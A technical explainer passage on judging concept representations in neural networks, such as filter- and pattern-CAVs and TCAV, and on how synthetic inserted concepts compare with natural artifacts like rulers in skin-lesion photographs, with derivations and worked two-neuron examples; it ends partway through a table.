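# Evaluating Concept Representations on Synthetic and Real-World Data

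## What is a concept representation, and what should it be good for?

A concept representation is a part of a neural network's internal activity that researchers take to stand for a human idea, such as "stripes", "ruler" or "watermark". A neural network turns an input (a photograph, say) into an output (a diagnosis) through many steps of arithmetic. Training on examples sets the details of those steps, but the numbers they produce along the way aren't labeled with what they represent. Finding concepts among these numbers is part of interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers often compare methods for finding concepts on synthetic tasks, where they know the right answer because they created the concept themselves.

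Such a method would be useful in skin-cancer diagnosis. Close-up photographs of moles often contain a ruler, a band-aid or ink from a surgical pen, none of which makes a mole malignant. For *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (2021), Winkler, Sies and colleagues digitally added six different scale bars to photographs of the same 130 lesions, 107 benign and 23 malignant, and ran them through a commercial classifier trained on more than 150,000 images. Without the bars, the classifier recognised 87.9% of the benign lesions as benign. Four of the six bars cut that figure to between 43.9% and zero, so in the worst case the classifier labelled every benign lesion a melanoma. Real ink had a similar effect in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), where the figure for another approved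 classifier fell from 84.1% to 45.8% when the skin around the lesions was marked with violet ink.

The likely cause is the training data. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) note in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* that ruler marks appear more often with malignant lesions in the ISIC archive, a public collection that many researchers train on. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* that band-aids mostly accompany benign lesions, so a classifier that relied on them could call a malignant lesion benign, which is the more dangerous error. Nauta and colleagues measured this kind of error for coloured calibration patches, which appear in 46% of the archive's benign images and in none of its malignant ones. When they pasted patches into malignant images that their classifier had got right, it changed its prediction to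 benign for 69.5% of them.

Suppose an engineer suspects that her classifier relies on rulers. She can paste rulers into photographs and see whether the diagnosis changes, but Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that such tests need an artifact that is easy to identify and cut out of the image. Pasting also won't tell her which of her 20,000 training photographs already contain a ruler, or give her a way to make the classifier stop using rulers. For both, she would like to find the network's internal representation of "ruler".

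### Activations and directions

A network consists of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, computes a new list from it and passes the new list on. The list a layer computes for an input is the activation at that layer, and each position in the list is a neuron. A layer with 512 neurons therefore turns every photograph into a point in 512-dimensional space, just as two numbers fix a point on a map.

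A direction in this space specifies how much to raise or lower each neuron's activation. If adding a ruler to a photograph shifts the activations in roughly the same way whatever the photograph shows, that shared shift is a direction for "ruler". The engineer's choice of layer matters because networks tend to form simple concepts such as colours and edges in early layers, and more abstract ones such as "band-aid" closer to the output.

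The simplest candidate for a concept representation is a single neuron. To test one, we can collect the photographs that activate it most strongly and check whether they all show the same thing, such as a ruler. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes a stricter test, which compares the image region where the neuron is active with the region a person has outlined as the concept, and divides their overlap by their combined area. Single neurons are often poor concept representations, because several may respond to the same concept and one may respond to several unrelated things. A concept bottleneck model avoids this problem because its developers train each neuron in one layer to predict one named concept, and the final label depends only on those predictions. This approach requires training data with a label for every concept, and it doesn't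 help with existing networks.

The usual tool for an existing network is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the network's activations to predict whether a concept is present. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) used a probe to represent a concept. They gathered examples of the concept (striped textures, for instance) and a set of random images, trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations, and took the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, which they called a concept activation vector (CAV). Some of their experiments needed only 30 pictures from a search engine. This kind of CAV is more fully called a filter-CAV, because it consists of the classifier's weights, which engineers also call a filter.

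*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer et al., 2022) proposed an alternative, the pattern-CAV, which describes how activations vary with the concept label. For yes/no labels, it is the average activation of photographs with a ruler minus the average of those without. The two CAVs can point in quite different directions even when they are computed from the same labelled photographs.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without concept labels. It is a separate network that learns to reconstruct each activation of a layer in the original network from a few active features. These come from a very large set, usually with more features than the layer has neurons. Each feature is called an SAE latent, and the hope is that most latents have a single meaning. After training, someone still has to work out which latent, if any, means "ruler". *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for language models, describes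 an SAE pipeline in which a language model labels the latents.

All of these except the single neuron and the latent are based on the assumption that a concept is a straight line through activation space. A concept activation region is instead a curved region, marked out using labelled examples, in which the concept counts as present. This allows for a concept that takes several different forms, but there is no longer one direction to add or subtract.

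### Three jobs

The engineer might want a "ruler" representation to find the photographs that contain rulers, to learn whether rulers affect the diagnosis, or to stop them from affecting it, and success means something different in each case.

Detection means finding the photographs that contain a ruler. Each photograph $x$ is scored by the dot product $v \cdot a(x)$ of a direction $v$ and the photograph's activation $a(x)$, which grows as the activation moves along the direction. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues rank a whole dataset by these scores, have a person check the top of the list, correct the labels and refit the CAV. Detection is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen photograph with a ruler scores higher than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

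A good AUROC can still mislead, because detecting things that tend to accompany the concept also raises the score. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, which they thought might relate to ties or suits. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses the term concept alignment to mean that a probe has learned the intended concept rather than things that accompany it. A concept such as a ruler may also be perfectly detectable in the activations but play no part in the diagnosis. Lee and colleagues point out that because researchers train probes separately from the network, a probe may pick up information that the network never uses.

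Whether the model uses the concept is the question for which Kim and colleagues designed Testing with CAVs, or TCAV. Let $h_k$ be the part of the network that turns the activation into a score for class $k$, here melanoma. Its gradient $\nabla h_k$ lists, neuron by neuron, how fast that score rises when the neuron rises a little. The sensitivity of the score to a small step along the CAV $v$ is then

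$$S(x) = \nabla h_k(a(x)) \cdot v$$

and the TCAV score is the share of images in the class for which this sensitivity is positive:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

where $X_k$ is the set of all inputs with label $k$. A score of 0.9 for rulers and melanoma would mean that in nine out of ten melanoma photographs a small step towards "ruler" raises the melanoma score. A score near 0.5 means no consistent influence. Since any set of images yields some CAV, even a random one, Kim and colleagues retrain the CAV many times, typically 500, against fresh random images and keep the result only if the scores differ significantly from 0.5. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde and colleagues take the share over images that contain the concept instead of over the whole class, so TCAV scores from the two papers are not directly comparable.

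For most networks, nobody knows how much the model really uses a concept, so researchers can't check a TCAV score directly. They can sometimes check the CAV, the direction used to compute the score. If the same photograph exists with and without the ruler, the difference between its two activations is the ground-truth direction. The cosine between this direction and the CAV is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Pahde and colleagues average this cosine over many photographs. The measure is indirect, because a cosine of 1 shows that the CAV points in the right direction but not how much the model uses the concept.

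Finally, researchers use concept representations to change the model. One way to remove an artifact's influence is to subtract the component along the CAV from each activation. Another, which Pahde and colleagues use, is to continue training the network with a penalty on the output's sensitivity to that direction. Researchers then measure accuracy on two test sets, one without the artifact and one with it in every image. A successful repair raises accuracy on the second set without lowering it on the first. In language models, researchers often strengthen a concept instead, by pushing the activations towards it while the model generates text. This is called steering, and they judge it by rating the text.

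### Why one direction rarely serves for everything

A hypothetical layer with two neurons illustrates the conflict. The first neuron's activation rises by 1 when the photograph contains a ruler, and it also rises and falls with glare from the flash. The second neuron responds only to glare. Adding a ruler changes only the first neuron's activation, so the ground-truth direction is (1, 0).

A linear classifier trained to spot rulers will do better with (1, −1) than with the true direction. Subtracting the second neuron's activation from the first's cancels the glare and leaves the ruler, so the AUROC is 1, even though the cosine between the classifier's direction and the true one is only about 0.71. The true direction ranks photographs less accurately because one with strong glare and no ruler can outscore a dim one that has a ruler.

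Suppose next that the melanoma score depends only on the second neuron, so rulers have no effect on the diagnosis. The gradient is then (0, 1). Its dot product with the true direction is zero, which Pahde and colleagues treat as the neutral score of 0.5. Its dot product with (1, −1) is −1 for every photograph, so the TCAV score is 0, which wrongly indicates, as strongly as the score can, that rulers count against melanoma. The significance test would not help, because every batch of random images contains glare and each retraining therefore arrives at about the same tilted direction.

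The direction (1, −1) also works poorly for removing the ruler signal. Subtracting the component along it leaves half of the signal in the first neuron and moves the other half into the second, which had none before, so the diagnosis now depends on rulers. Subtracting the component along (1, 0) sets the first neuron to zero and leaves the second unchanged.

Glare is a distractor here, meaning a variation in the activations that does not come from the concept. The filter-CAV behaves like (1, −1) and the pattern-CAV like (1, 0). Consistent with this, Pahde and colleagues found higher AUROC for filter-CAVs and higher cosine for pattern-CAVs on three datasets with artificial concepts. They conclude that the choice should depend on the task, and they expect filter-CAVs to be better when the only goal is to detect whether a concept is present.

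### Four kinds of synthetic task

Computing the cosine requires the same photograph with and without the ruler, and ordinary collections almost never contain such pairs. Synthetic tasks are appealing in large part because they can supply them. These tasks come in four kinds, which differ in how much is known and in how far they depart from ordinary data.

The smallest departure from real data is to insert a concept into real inputs, as Winkler and colleagues did with scale bars. Pahde and colleagues printed timestamps on 1% of the melanoma images in a skin dataset before training. In a hand X-ray dataset, they brightened 20% of the images in one age group. The rest of each image stays real, and every altered image has an unaltered version.

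Researchers can also render the whole scene. FunnyBirds contains computer-drawn birds assembled from parts such as beaks and wings. In the version that Pahde and colleagues built, exactly one part defines each of ten classes, and the program picks the other parts at random. A network that classifies these birds correctly must be using the defining part, so researchers can check TCAV scores against a known answer. However, the images lack the camera noise, differences in clinical practice and concepts with unclear boundaries that occur in real data.

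A third option uses no images and often no network. The researcher chooses a concept direction, adds random distractors and treats the sums as activations, much as in the example of the ruler and the glare. The researcher then knows everything about the concept exactly, including its direction, but has to assume that real activations have this form, because the test cannot show whether they do.

Evaluations on language models commonly use inputs written by a generative model. *AxBench* starts from short descriptions of concepts, has a language model produce responses that express each concept and responses that don't, and scores methods separately on detection and steering. The texts are fluent and easy to produce in any number, but their labels are only as good as the generating model's ability to apply the concept, and the texts come with no ground-truth direction.

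The kind of data matters because there is reason to doubt that methods keep their rank from one kind to another. In the two-neuron example, glare was independent of the ruler, as it is when a researcher inserts rulers at random. In a real clinic, staff may use the ruler mainly for larger moles, or only in a room with a bad lamp, and then photographs with a ruler differ on average from those without one in more than the ruler. Research on language models already has an open dispute over which methods steer better. *AxBench* reports in its subtitle that "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders", while *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which takes its labels from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, replies in its own title that "Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines". Differences in data may not fully explain the disagreement. But an engineer who chooses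 a method from a synthetic ranking is assuming that the best method there will also be best on natural concepts, such as the rulers and band-aids that were in the photographs before anyone thought of testing for them.

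## What can be measured with an inserted concept that cannot be measured with a natural one?

Inserted concepts allow measurements that ordinary photographs don't. Researchers who add the concept themselves have an exact label for every image. They can compute the direction in which the concept shifts the activations, and they can arrange the training data so that the network can, or even must, use the concept. On a natural dataset they have to estimate all of this, so a poor result may come from a bad estimate rather than a bad method. However, rankings from synthetic tasks may not carry over to natural concepts.

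### Exact labels and matched pairs

Labels for an inserted concept are exact because the program that prints a timestamp on a photograph can also record that it did so. This matters because wrong labels lower some methods' scores more than others. Suppose annotators overlook faint rulers, so 10% of the photographs they mark as having no ruler contain one. A detector that finds every ruler, faint or not, and gives them all the same high score will tie in 10% of the comparisons that make up its AUROC. A tie counts as half a win, so this detector scores 0.95. A worse detector that misses exactly the rulers the annotators missed scores 1. With inserted rulers, the better detector would score higher.

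Inserting the ruler also makes it possible to compute the ground-truth direction, which for a photograph $x^+$ with the ruler and its copy $x^-$ without it is

$$h_{gt} = a(x^+) - a(x^-)$$

The lesion, skin, lighting and camera are the same in both versions, so the difference comes only from inserting the ruler, including the loss of whatever it covers. With natural photographs, an engineer could only compare photographs from two different groups of patients, and the difference would also include the effects of everything else that distinguishes the groups.

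Each pair gives its own direction. Networks aren't linear, and a ruler on dark skin may shift the activations differently from the same ruler on pale skin. This is why Pahde and colleagues, in *Navigating Neural Space*, compare the CAV with each pair's direction separately before they average the cosines. The average can only reach 1 if all the shifts point the same way. Scale each shift to length 1 and call it $u_i$, and let $h$ be a CAV of length 1. Then

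$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h \cdot u_i = h \cdot \bar{u} \le \lVert \bar{u} \rVert$$

where $\bar{u}$ is the mean of the $n$ shifts. If half of the shifts point 30 degrees to one side of some direction and half point 30 degrees to the other, no CAV can average more than about 0.87. A low average may therefore mean that the CAV is poor, or that the concept has no single direction to find. Researchers who have the pairs can compute $\lVert \bar{u} \rVert$ and tell these cases apart.

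### Captions: an early test of reliance

Knowing what a network relies on is harder, as Kim and colleagues found when they tested TCAV in the paper that introduced it. They collected photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a word at the bottom of each. In the noise-free version, the word was always the correct class name, so a network could learn to use the caption, the object, or both. In the noisier versions, they replaced some captions with random words such as "rabbit", so that at a noise level of 0.3 each caption had a 30% chance of being replaced. They trained four networks, each at a different noise level.

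This design let the networks use the image, the caption or both, but didn't show which they used. To find out, Kim and colleagues tested each network on photographs without captions, reasoning that accuracy would stay high only if the network had learned to recognise the object. For cabs, the networks relied more on the image than on the caption at every noise level, even when the caption was always right and would have been enough by itself. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the noise level, which suggests that the networks relied more on the image as the captions became less reliable. Kim and colleagues also computed TCAV scores, using one CAV for the image and another for the caption, and these followed the same pattern. To isolate the caption for its CAV, they randomly shuffled all the other pixels.

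The same photographs exposed a weakness in saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a prediction. Kim and colleagues showed such maps to 50 people online and asked them to rate how important the image and the caption were to the network. People chose the right answer only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. With ordinary photographs, nobody could have shown that they were wrong. This is probably the best argument for synthetic tasks, because without a known answer, a method can produce convincing explanations for years before anyone can check whether they are right.

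Kim and colleagues rightly call their check an "approximated ground truth". A network that has learned both the caption and the object will do well without captions, although a misleading caption might still change its prediction. The networks were also trained only on captioned photographs, so some of the lost accuracy could come from the unfamiliar format. With three classes and four networks, the experiment shows that TCAV can detect a large difference in reliance on captions, but not the smallest difference it can detect.

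### Timestamps and brightness

Pahde and colleagues also inserted concepts into the datasets for *Navigating Neural Space*, but theirs look more like accidents of medical data collection. Their skin dataset has 25,331 photographs in eight diagnostic classes, and they added a timestamp to 1% of the melanomas and to no other class. In training, an inserted timestamp therefore always indicates melanoma, but the network still has to recognise the other 99% of melanomas by the lesion itself.

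A network has to estimate bone age from the 12,611 hand X-rays, all of children. The brightened images all belong to one of five age groups, the one spanning 92 to 137 months. Pahde and colleagues chose brightness because it changes the whole image, unlike a timestamp, which occupies a corner that a heatmap can highlight.

In both datasets the network can use the artifact but doesn't have to. Pahde and colleagues checked whether it did by adding the artifact to every test image. VGG16, one of the three networks they trained, fell from 82% to 28% accuracy on the skin images, so it clearly relied on timestamps. EfficientNet-B0 fell less, from 87% to 55%.

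Researchers can check the TCAV score itself when they have both the true direction and a test of reliance. When Pahde and colleagues computed the score along the ground-truth direction, it was 0.39 away from neutral for EfficientNet-B0 and only 0.14 away for VGG16, although VGG16 had lost more accuracy. They measured the two networks at different depths, so the comparison is rough. A plausible reason for the mismatch is that TCAV counts how often a tiny step along the direction raises the class score, while adding a whole timestamp is a much larger change.

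For real band-aids, Pahde and colleagues had to approximate these measurements. They used automatically computed masks to cut band-aids out of photographs and paste them onto others, then took the ground-truth direction from the pasted versions. They describe this automated evaluation as error-prone. Their test on a natural artifact therefore still relied on insertion to obtain a direction and to check reliance.

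### Birds made of parts

Researchers have even more control when they render the whole image. For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) designed four beaks, three pairs of eyes, four kinds of feet, nine tails and six kinds of wings, which combine into 2,592 possible birds. They picked 50 combinations at random as species and rendered 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with random background objects, lighting and viewpoints. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds correctly.

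To estimate how much a network relies on a bird's beak, Hesse and colleagues render the same bird without a beak and measure how the output changes. Researchers often blank out pixels in photographs for a similar purpose, but the result looks unlike the training data, and the network may react to the strange patch instead of the missing beak. Hesse and colleagues avoid this problem by including birds with missing parts in the training set. The correct answer for such a bird assigns equal probability to every species that has all of its remaining parts.

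Hesse and colleagues put "ground truth" in quotation marks because removing one part at a time assumes that the parts contribute separately, and real networks may combine them. Suppose a network can recognise a species by its beak alone or its tail alone. Removing either one changes little, so both look unimportant, although the network may use both. For one of their tests, they work out every set of parts that would be enough to identify the species, and compare an explanation with the set it matches best.

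The ten-class version in *Navigating Neural Space* removes this ambiguity because only one part of each bird carries information about its class. Pahde and colleagues defined four classes by yellow beaks of different shapes and six by wings that differ in shape and colour. They rendered 500 training images and 100 test images per class. If a network classifies these birds well, a TCAV score of 0.5 for the defining part must be wrong. No collection of natural photographs would allow the same certainty, since real birds differ in many ways at once.

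The ground-truth direction is less clean here than for the timestamp. Pahde and colleagues replace the defining part with another chosen at random instead of removing it, so the direction represents "this beak and not that one". In their example, the replacement is a yellow beak that defines a different class. The difference in activations then combines the loss of evidence for one class with new evidence for another.

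### Flaws in natural datasets

The quality of human labels is a problem for anyone who dismisses these datasets as toys and wants methods tested on real photographs instead. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models published since 2020, examined the ten datasets that appeared most often, and found at least one of four problems in each.

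| Dataset | What the model predicts | Papers | Noisy labels | Missing labels | Subjective concepts | No clear use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | Bird species | 72 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AwA2 | Animal species | 22 | yes | yes | | yes |
| CelebA | Facial attributes | 21 | yes | | yes | yes |
| SkinCon | Type of skin lesion | 15 | yes | | yes | |
| Derm7pt | Melanoma | 10 | | | yes | |
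| CheXpert | Chest abnormalities | 7 | yes | yes | yes | |
| OAI | Severity of osteoarthritis | 6 | could not check | yes | | |
| PH2 | Melanoma | 4 | | | yes | |
| CEBaB | Restaurant ratings | 4 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| DTD | Material texture | 4 | | | yes | yes |

Labels are noisy if annotators made mistakes or were unsure. They are missing if nobody recorded a value, such as when a part of a bird is "not visible" in CUB-200 or a finding is "not mentioned" in CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. A dataset has no clear use if correcting one of its concepts would serve no practical purpose. For example, if a model predicts how attractive a face is from attributes such as a smile, it is hard to say whom correcting the "smiling" label would help.

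The cost of labeling explains much of this. CUB-200, for example, has 11,788 photographs, and labeling each one for 312 concepts takes almost 3.7 million labels. Researchers have therefore reused datasets built for other purposes, or have had language models define the concepts and labels, which introduces errors that are hard to measure. They have also relied on very few datasets. CUB-200 appears in 72 of the 123 papers, so quirks in its bird annotations may have influenced which methods researchers think work.

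Skirzyński and colleagues argue that evaluations on natural data may confuse faults in a model with faults in the data. If a concept bottleneck model does badly on birds, its design may be poor, the annotators may have mislabelled the beaks, or the list of concepts may leave out a feature needed to identify the species. A missing concept is especially hard to notice in natural data because nobody has the complete list. Skirzyński and colleagues wrote the rule for labelling a set of computer-drawn robots, so they could trace a model's errors to the shape of the robots' feet, which its concepts didn't cover.

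The choice of dataset matters even when the labels are good. *Overlooked Factors in Concept Based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, 2023) considers methods that explain a network using a separate labelled dataset, and warns that the explanations can depend heavily on the choice of that dataset. In one example, the explanation of a network's "bedroom" prediction combines 37 visual concepts, some of which are harder to learn than "bedroom" itself.

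So a natural benchmark can also rank methods wrongly, as in the example of the overlooked rulers. It is unclear how often this happens, because the survey records whether each dataset has a problem but not how many labels are affected, and it doesn't rerun any comparison with corrected labels. Skirzyński and colleagues were also arguing for their own synthetic benchmarks, but even they recommend using these to diagnose models rather than rank them, and validating on real data as well.

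Eight of the ten datasets in the table contain subjective concepts, the most common problem in the survey, and Derm7pt and PH2 have no other problem. Their concepts include the pigment network, a pattern that dermatologists look for when they diagnose melanoma. Disagreement over such a pattern makes a method harder to score, but the method would also have to handle that disagreement in a clinic.

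### What insertion leaves out

Many useful concepts lack the sharp boundary that an exact label requires. For example, the labels in the bone-age dataset state whether a program brightened the X-ray, not whether it is bright, so an image that was already very bright counts as lacking the concept. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues describe natural artifacts with no such boundary, including slight colour shifts between medical scanners. They also point out that a network's representation of the colours that indicate a lesion may be entangled with natural variation in skin tone. It is hard to define the "without" image in a pair for a concept like that, so there may be no ground-truth direction to compute.

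Inserted concepts also vary too little. A program that prints timestamps makes near copies, whereas rulers in clinical photographs differ in colour, size and markings, and some are half out of the frame. Such differences can affect a network's output. Only four of Winkler and colleagues' six scale bars had a drastic effect on the classifier. A CAV could match the ground-truth direction for one style of ruler almost perfectly and still miss the others, and a test that contains only that style would not reveal the problem.

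The hardest thing to reproduce is how a natural concept relates to its surroundings. Hesse and colleagues tried to make their synthetic birds more realistic by adding photographic backgrounds and textured parts. The networks learned to ignore these additions and the results barely changed, so the simpler version was published. This is some evidence that realistic scenery isn't essential. But networks can learn to ignore scenery when it is unrelated to the class, and much of what surrounds a natural concept is related to the class or to other features of the image. Pahde and colleagues note that a natural artifact may cover part of a lesion, so masking it out could remove information needed for the diagnosis. Inserting rulers at random also breaks any link between rulers and large moles, so a test that does this can't show whether a CAV mixes the two.

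## Why does a randomly inserted watermark favour some methods?

Random insertion makes a watermark independent of the rest of the photograph. With enough examples, the pattern-CAV then points in the right direction, while a filter-CAV may still be far from it. If the concept tends to occur with another, as rulers may with large moles, the filter-CAV can be more accurate. A benchmark with random insertion therefore compares the two under conditions that favour the pattern-CAV. This difference comes from how each method uses means and covariances.

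### Two directions from one mean difference

Let $t$ be 1 for a photograph with the concept and 0 for one without, and let $a$ be its activation. The pattern-CAV comes from predicting each neuron's activation from $t$ with a straight line. The slopes of these lines, one per neuron, form the vector

$$h_{pat} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a,t)}{\mathrm{var}(t)}$$

Because $t$ has only two values, the best line for each neuron passes through its two group means. The slope is the difference between them, so

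$$h_{pat} = \mu_1 - \mu_0 = d$$

where $\mu_1$ is the average activation with the concept and $\mu_0$ the average without it. Some current work skips the regression and subtracts the means directly. *ConEx* (2026), a method that draws concept-based saliency maps, does this on the grounds that the result is more robust to perturbations than a classifier's weights.

A filter-CAV comes from the opposite task, predicting $t$ from all the neurons at once. In the least-squares version, the weights $w$ satisfy

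$$\Sigma_{tot}\, w = \mathrm{cov}(a,t) = \mathrm{var}(t)\, d$$

where $\Sigma_{tot}$ is the covariance matrix of all the activations, which records how much each neuron varies and how each pair of neurons varies together. Part of this variation comes from the gap between the two group means. The rest, $\Sigma$, is the variation within the groups. Writing the two parts separately gives

$$\left(\Sigma + \mathrm{var}(t)\, d d^\top\right) w = \mathrm{var}(t)\, d$$

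and moving the second part to the right-hand side gives $\Sigma w = \mathrm{var}(t)(1 - d \cdot w)\, d$. The factor in front of $d$ is a single positive number, which changes the length of the result but not its direction. Therefore

$$h_{filt} \propto \Sigma^{-1} d$$

Both CAVs start from the same mean difference, but only the filter-CAV corrects it for the variation within the groups. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ shrinks the difference's components along directions where activations vary a lot and enlarges those along directions where they vary little. If the variation is equally strong in every direction, the two CAVs point in the same direction.

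Neither linear support vector machines (SVMs), the usual choice for CAVs, nor logistic regression follows this formula exactly, but Pahde and colleagues prove a similar tendency for both. If two directions separate the group means equally well, the one along which activations vary less gives a better expected fit. For SVMs, the proof assumes a large sample that a straight boundary can separate perfectly.

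### Signal and distractor

The distinction between filters and patterns comes from brain research. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) objected to the common practice of reading a classifier's weights as a map of the brain regions involved in a task. Their simplest example uses the same arithmetic as the ruler and glare example, with a heartbeat replacing the glare and two sensors replacing the neurons.

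In another of their examples, the classifier gives the larger weight to a sensor that carries no signal. The average recording is (1.5, 0) in one condition and (−1.5, 0) in the other, so only the first sensor distinguishes them. The noise has variance 1.02 in the first sensor and 0.15 in the second, with a covariance of −0.30. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2). Its output has a 0.92 correlation with the condition, compared with 0.83 for the first sensor alone and 0.04 for the second. But the cosine between its weights and the true direction, (1, 0), is only 0.45. Haufe and colleagues point out that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

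Haufe and colleagues explain that a filter has to amplify the signal and also suppress everything else. To suppress a strong disturbance, the filter should be as close as possible to perpendicular to it. Unless the disturbance is perpendicular to the signal, this means turning away from the signal's direction. They also show that multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix of the data undoes this turn. For a least-squares filter, $\Sigma_{tot} w$ is $\mathrm{cov}(a,t)$, which has the same direction as the pattern-CAV.

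The conversion relies on an assumption that matters a great deal for natural concepts. Write the activation as

$$a = h\,t + \varepsilon$$

where $h$ is the true direction and $\varepsilon$ is everything else, including other concepts. The difference between the group means is then

$$d = h + \left(E[\varepsilon \mid t=1] - E[\varepsilon \mid t=0]\right)$$

Haufe and colleagues assume that $\varepsilon$ is uncorrelated with the signal, so the term in brackets is zero and $d = h$. Pahde and colleagues make a similar assumption when they prove that noise leaves the pattern-CAV unchanged on average. The assumption is reasonable for a heartbeat, which is unlikely to differ between two conditions of an experiment, and random insertion guarantees it for a watermark. It may well be false for rulers in a clinic, in which case the bracket contains the average difference between the kinds of lesion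 that staff photograph with and without a ruler.

Neuroscientists who use the conversion today know about the problem. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* reports only the magnitudes of its patterns because correlations between brain sources and other factors can affect their signs.

### The toy experiments

Pahde and colleagues illustrated the filter-CAV's errors with simulated activations of two neurons. Half of the simulated inputs contain the concept, which adds (1, 0) to the activations, and all contain random noise.

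In one experiment, Pahde and colleagues multiplied the first neuron's values by 1,000. The true direction still lies along that neuron, and the mean difference grows 1,000-fold. But a logistic regression's weight on the neuron shrinks 1,000-fold, because larger values need a smaller weight to produce the same score. With unlimited data this would do no harm here, since the weight on the second neuron would be exactly zero, but in a finite sample it never is. If the fitted weights were (1, 0.01) before the rescaling, they become (0.001, 0.01) afterwards, and the cosine with the true direction drops from almost 1 to about 0.1. Engineers can prevent this by bringing all neurons to a common scale before they fit the classifier, a step that Pahde and colleagues say is commonly neglected. The error doesn't depend on random insertion, so it would affect filter-CAVs on natural concepts too.

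A second experiment concerns the direction of the noise. Pahde and colleagues added a random amount of the vector $(\sin\tau, \cos\tau)$ to every activation and varied the angle $\tau$. If the added amount has variance 1 and the background noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in each neuron, the filter-CAV is proportional to

$$\left(1,\; -\frac{\sin\tau\cos\tau}{\sigma^2 + \cos^2\tau}\right)$$

The second entry is zero only if the distractor is parallel or perpendicular to the concept. With $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, the formula gives the lowest cosine, about 0.55, when the distractor lies roughly 17 degrees from the concept's direction. Distractors that resemble the concept are therefore especially harmful to a filter-CAV. The pattern-CAV stays at (1, 0) for every angle, apart from sampling error. Pahde and colleagues got the same result with 1,024 simulated neurons and 100 further distractors.

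They also used the rotating distractor to test TCAV. Their toy model separates two classes with the weights (1, −1), and some inputs of one class contain an artifact that adds (1, 1). The two vectors are perpendicular, so the artifact has no effect on the model's output. The pattern-CAV gave the correct sensitivity of zero at every distractor angle. The filter-CAV gave positive or negative sensitivities depending on the angle.

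The same mechanism seems to operate in trained networks. Pahde and colleagues found that, in medical networks with inserted artifacts, the filter-CAV departed further from the ground-truth direction on neurons with higher variance, while the pattern-CAV did not.

All of these simulations draw the distractor from the same distribution whether or not the concept is present. Pahde and colleagues say their distractor represents both the signals of other concepts and true noise. But the simulation only covers other concepts that are equally common with and without the one under study, so it leaves out cases such as a large mole making a ruler more likely to appear.

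### A worked reversal

The two-neuron example below adds such a concept. Its numbers are invented for illustration and come from no experiment.

In Case A, a researcher inserts rulers at random. A ruler adds (1, 0), so this is the true direction. Each neuron has background noise of variance 0.1, and glare adds a distractor of variance 1 along $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, which raises or lowers both neurons together. This is the rotation experiment with $\tau$ at 45 degrees. The covariance within each group is

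$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}0.1 & 0\\ 0 & 0.1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 0.5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

Glare is equally common in both groups and cancels out of the mean difference. The pattern-CAV is therefore (1, 0), and its cosine with the truth is 1. For the filter-CAV,

$$\Sigma^{-1} d = \frac{1}{0.11}\begin{pmatrix}0.6 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix}0.6\\-0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

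and the cosine is $0.6/\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 0.77$.

In Case B, the rulers come from a clinic. There is no glare, but a second concept, "large mole", adds (0, 2). Large moles appear in 80% of the photographs with a ruler and 20% of those without. On average they add 1.6 to the second neuron in the first group and 0.4 in the second, so

$$d = (1,\; 1.6 - 0.4) = (1,\; 1.2)$$

The pattern-CAV's cosine with the truth falls to $1/\sqrt{1 + 1.2^2} \approx 0.64$.

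The filter-CAV also takes into account how much moles vary within each group. A quantity that equals 2 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest has variance $2^2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.64$, and the result is the same for 20%. Adding the background noise gives variances of 0.1 for the first neuron and 0.74 for the second, with no covariance. Hence

$$\Sigma^{-1} d = \left(\frac{1}{0.1},\; \frac{1.2}{0.74}\right) \approx (10,\; 1.62)$$

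and the cosine is 0.99.

In Case B, the pattern-CAV for "ruler" is closer to the direction for "large mole" (cosine 0.77) than to the direction for "ruler". An engineer who tried to remove rulers by subtracting the component along this CAV would remove a larger share of the mole signal than of the ruler signal.

The filter-CAV does well because some large moles have no ruler and some small ones do. These exceptions make the second neuron vary within each group, so the classifier gives it less weight. Without them, the photographs with a ruler are exactly those with a large mole. The filter-CAV then loses its advantage, both CAVs have a cosine of 0.45, and no method can separate the two concepts using only these photographs and ruler labels.

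The methods can rank differently under other geometries, as the following variations on the example show. The percentages are how often the second concept appears with and without a ruler.

| Second concept adds | With / without ruler | Glare | Pattern-CAV cosine | Filter-CAV cosine |
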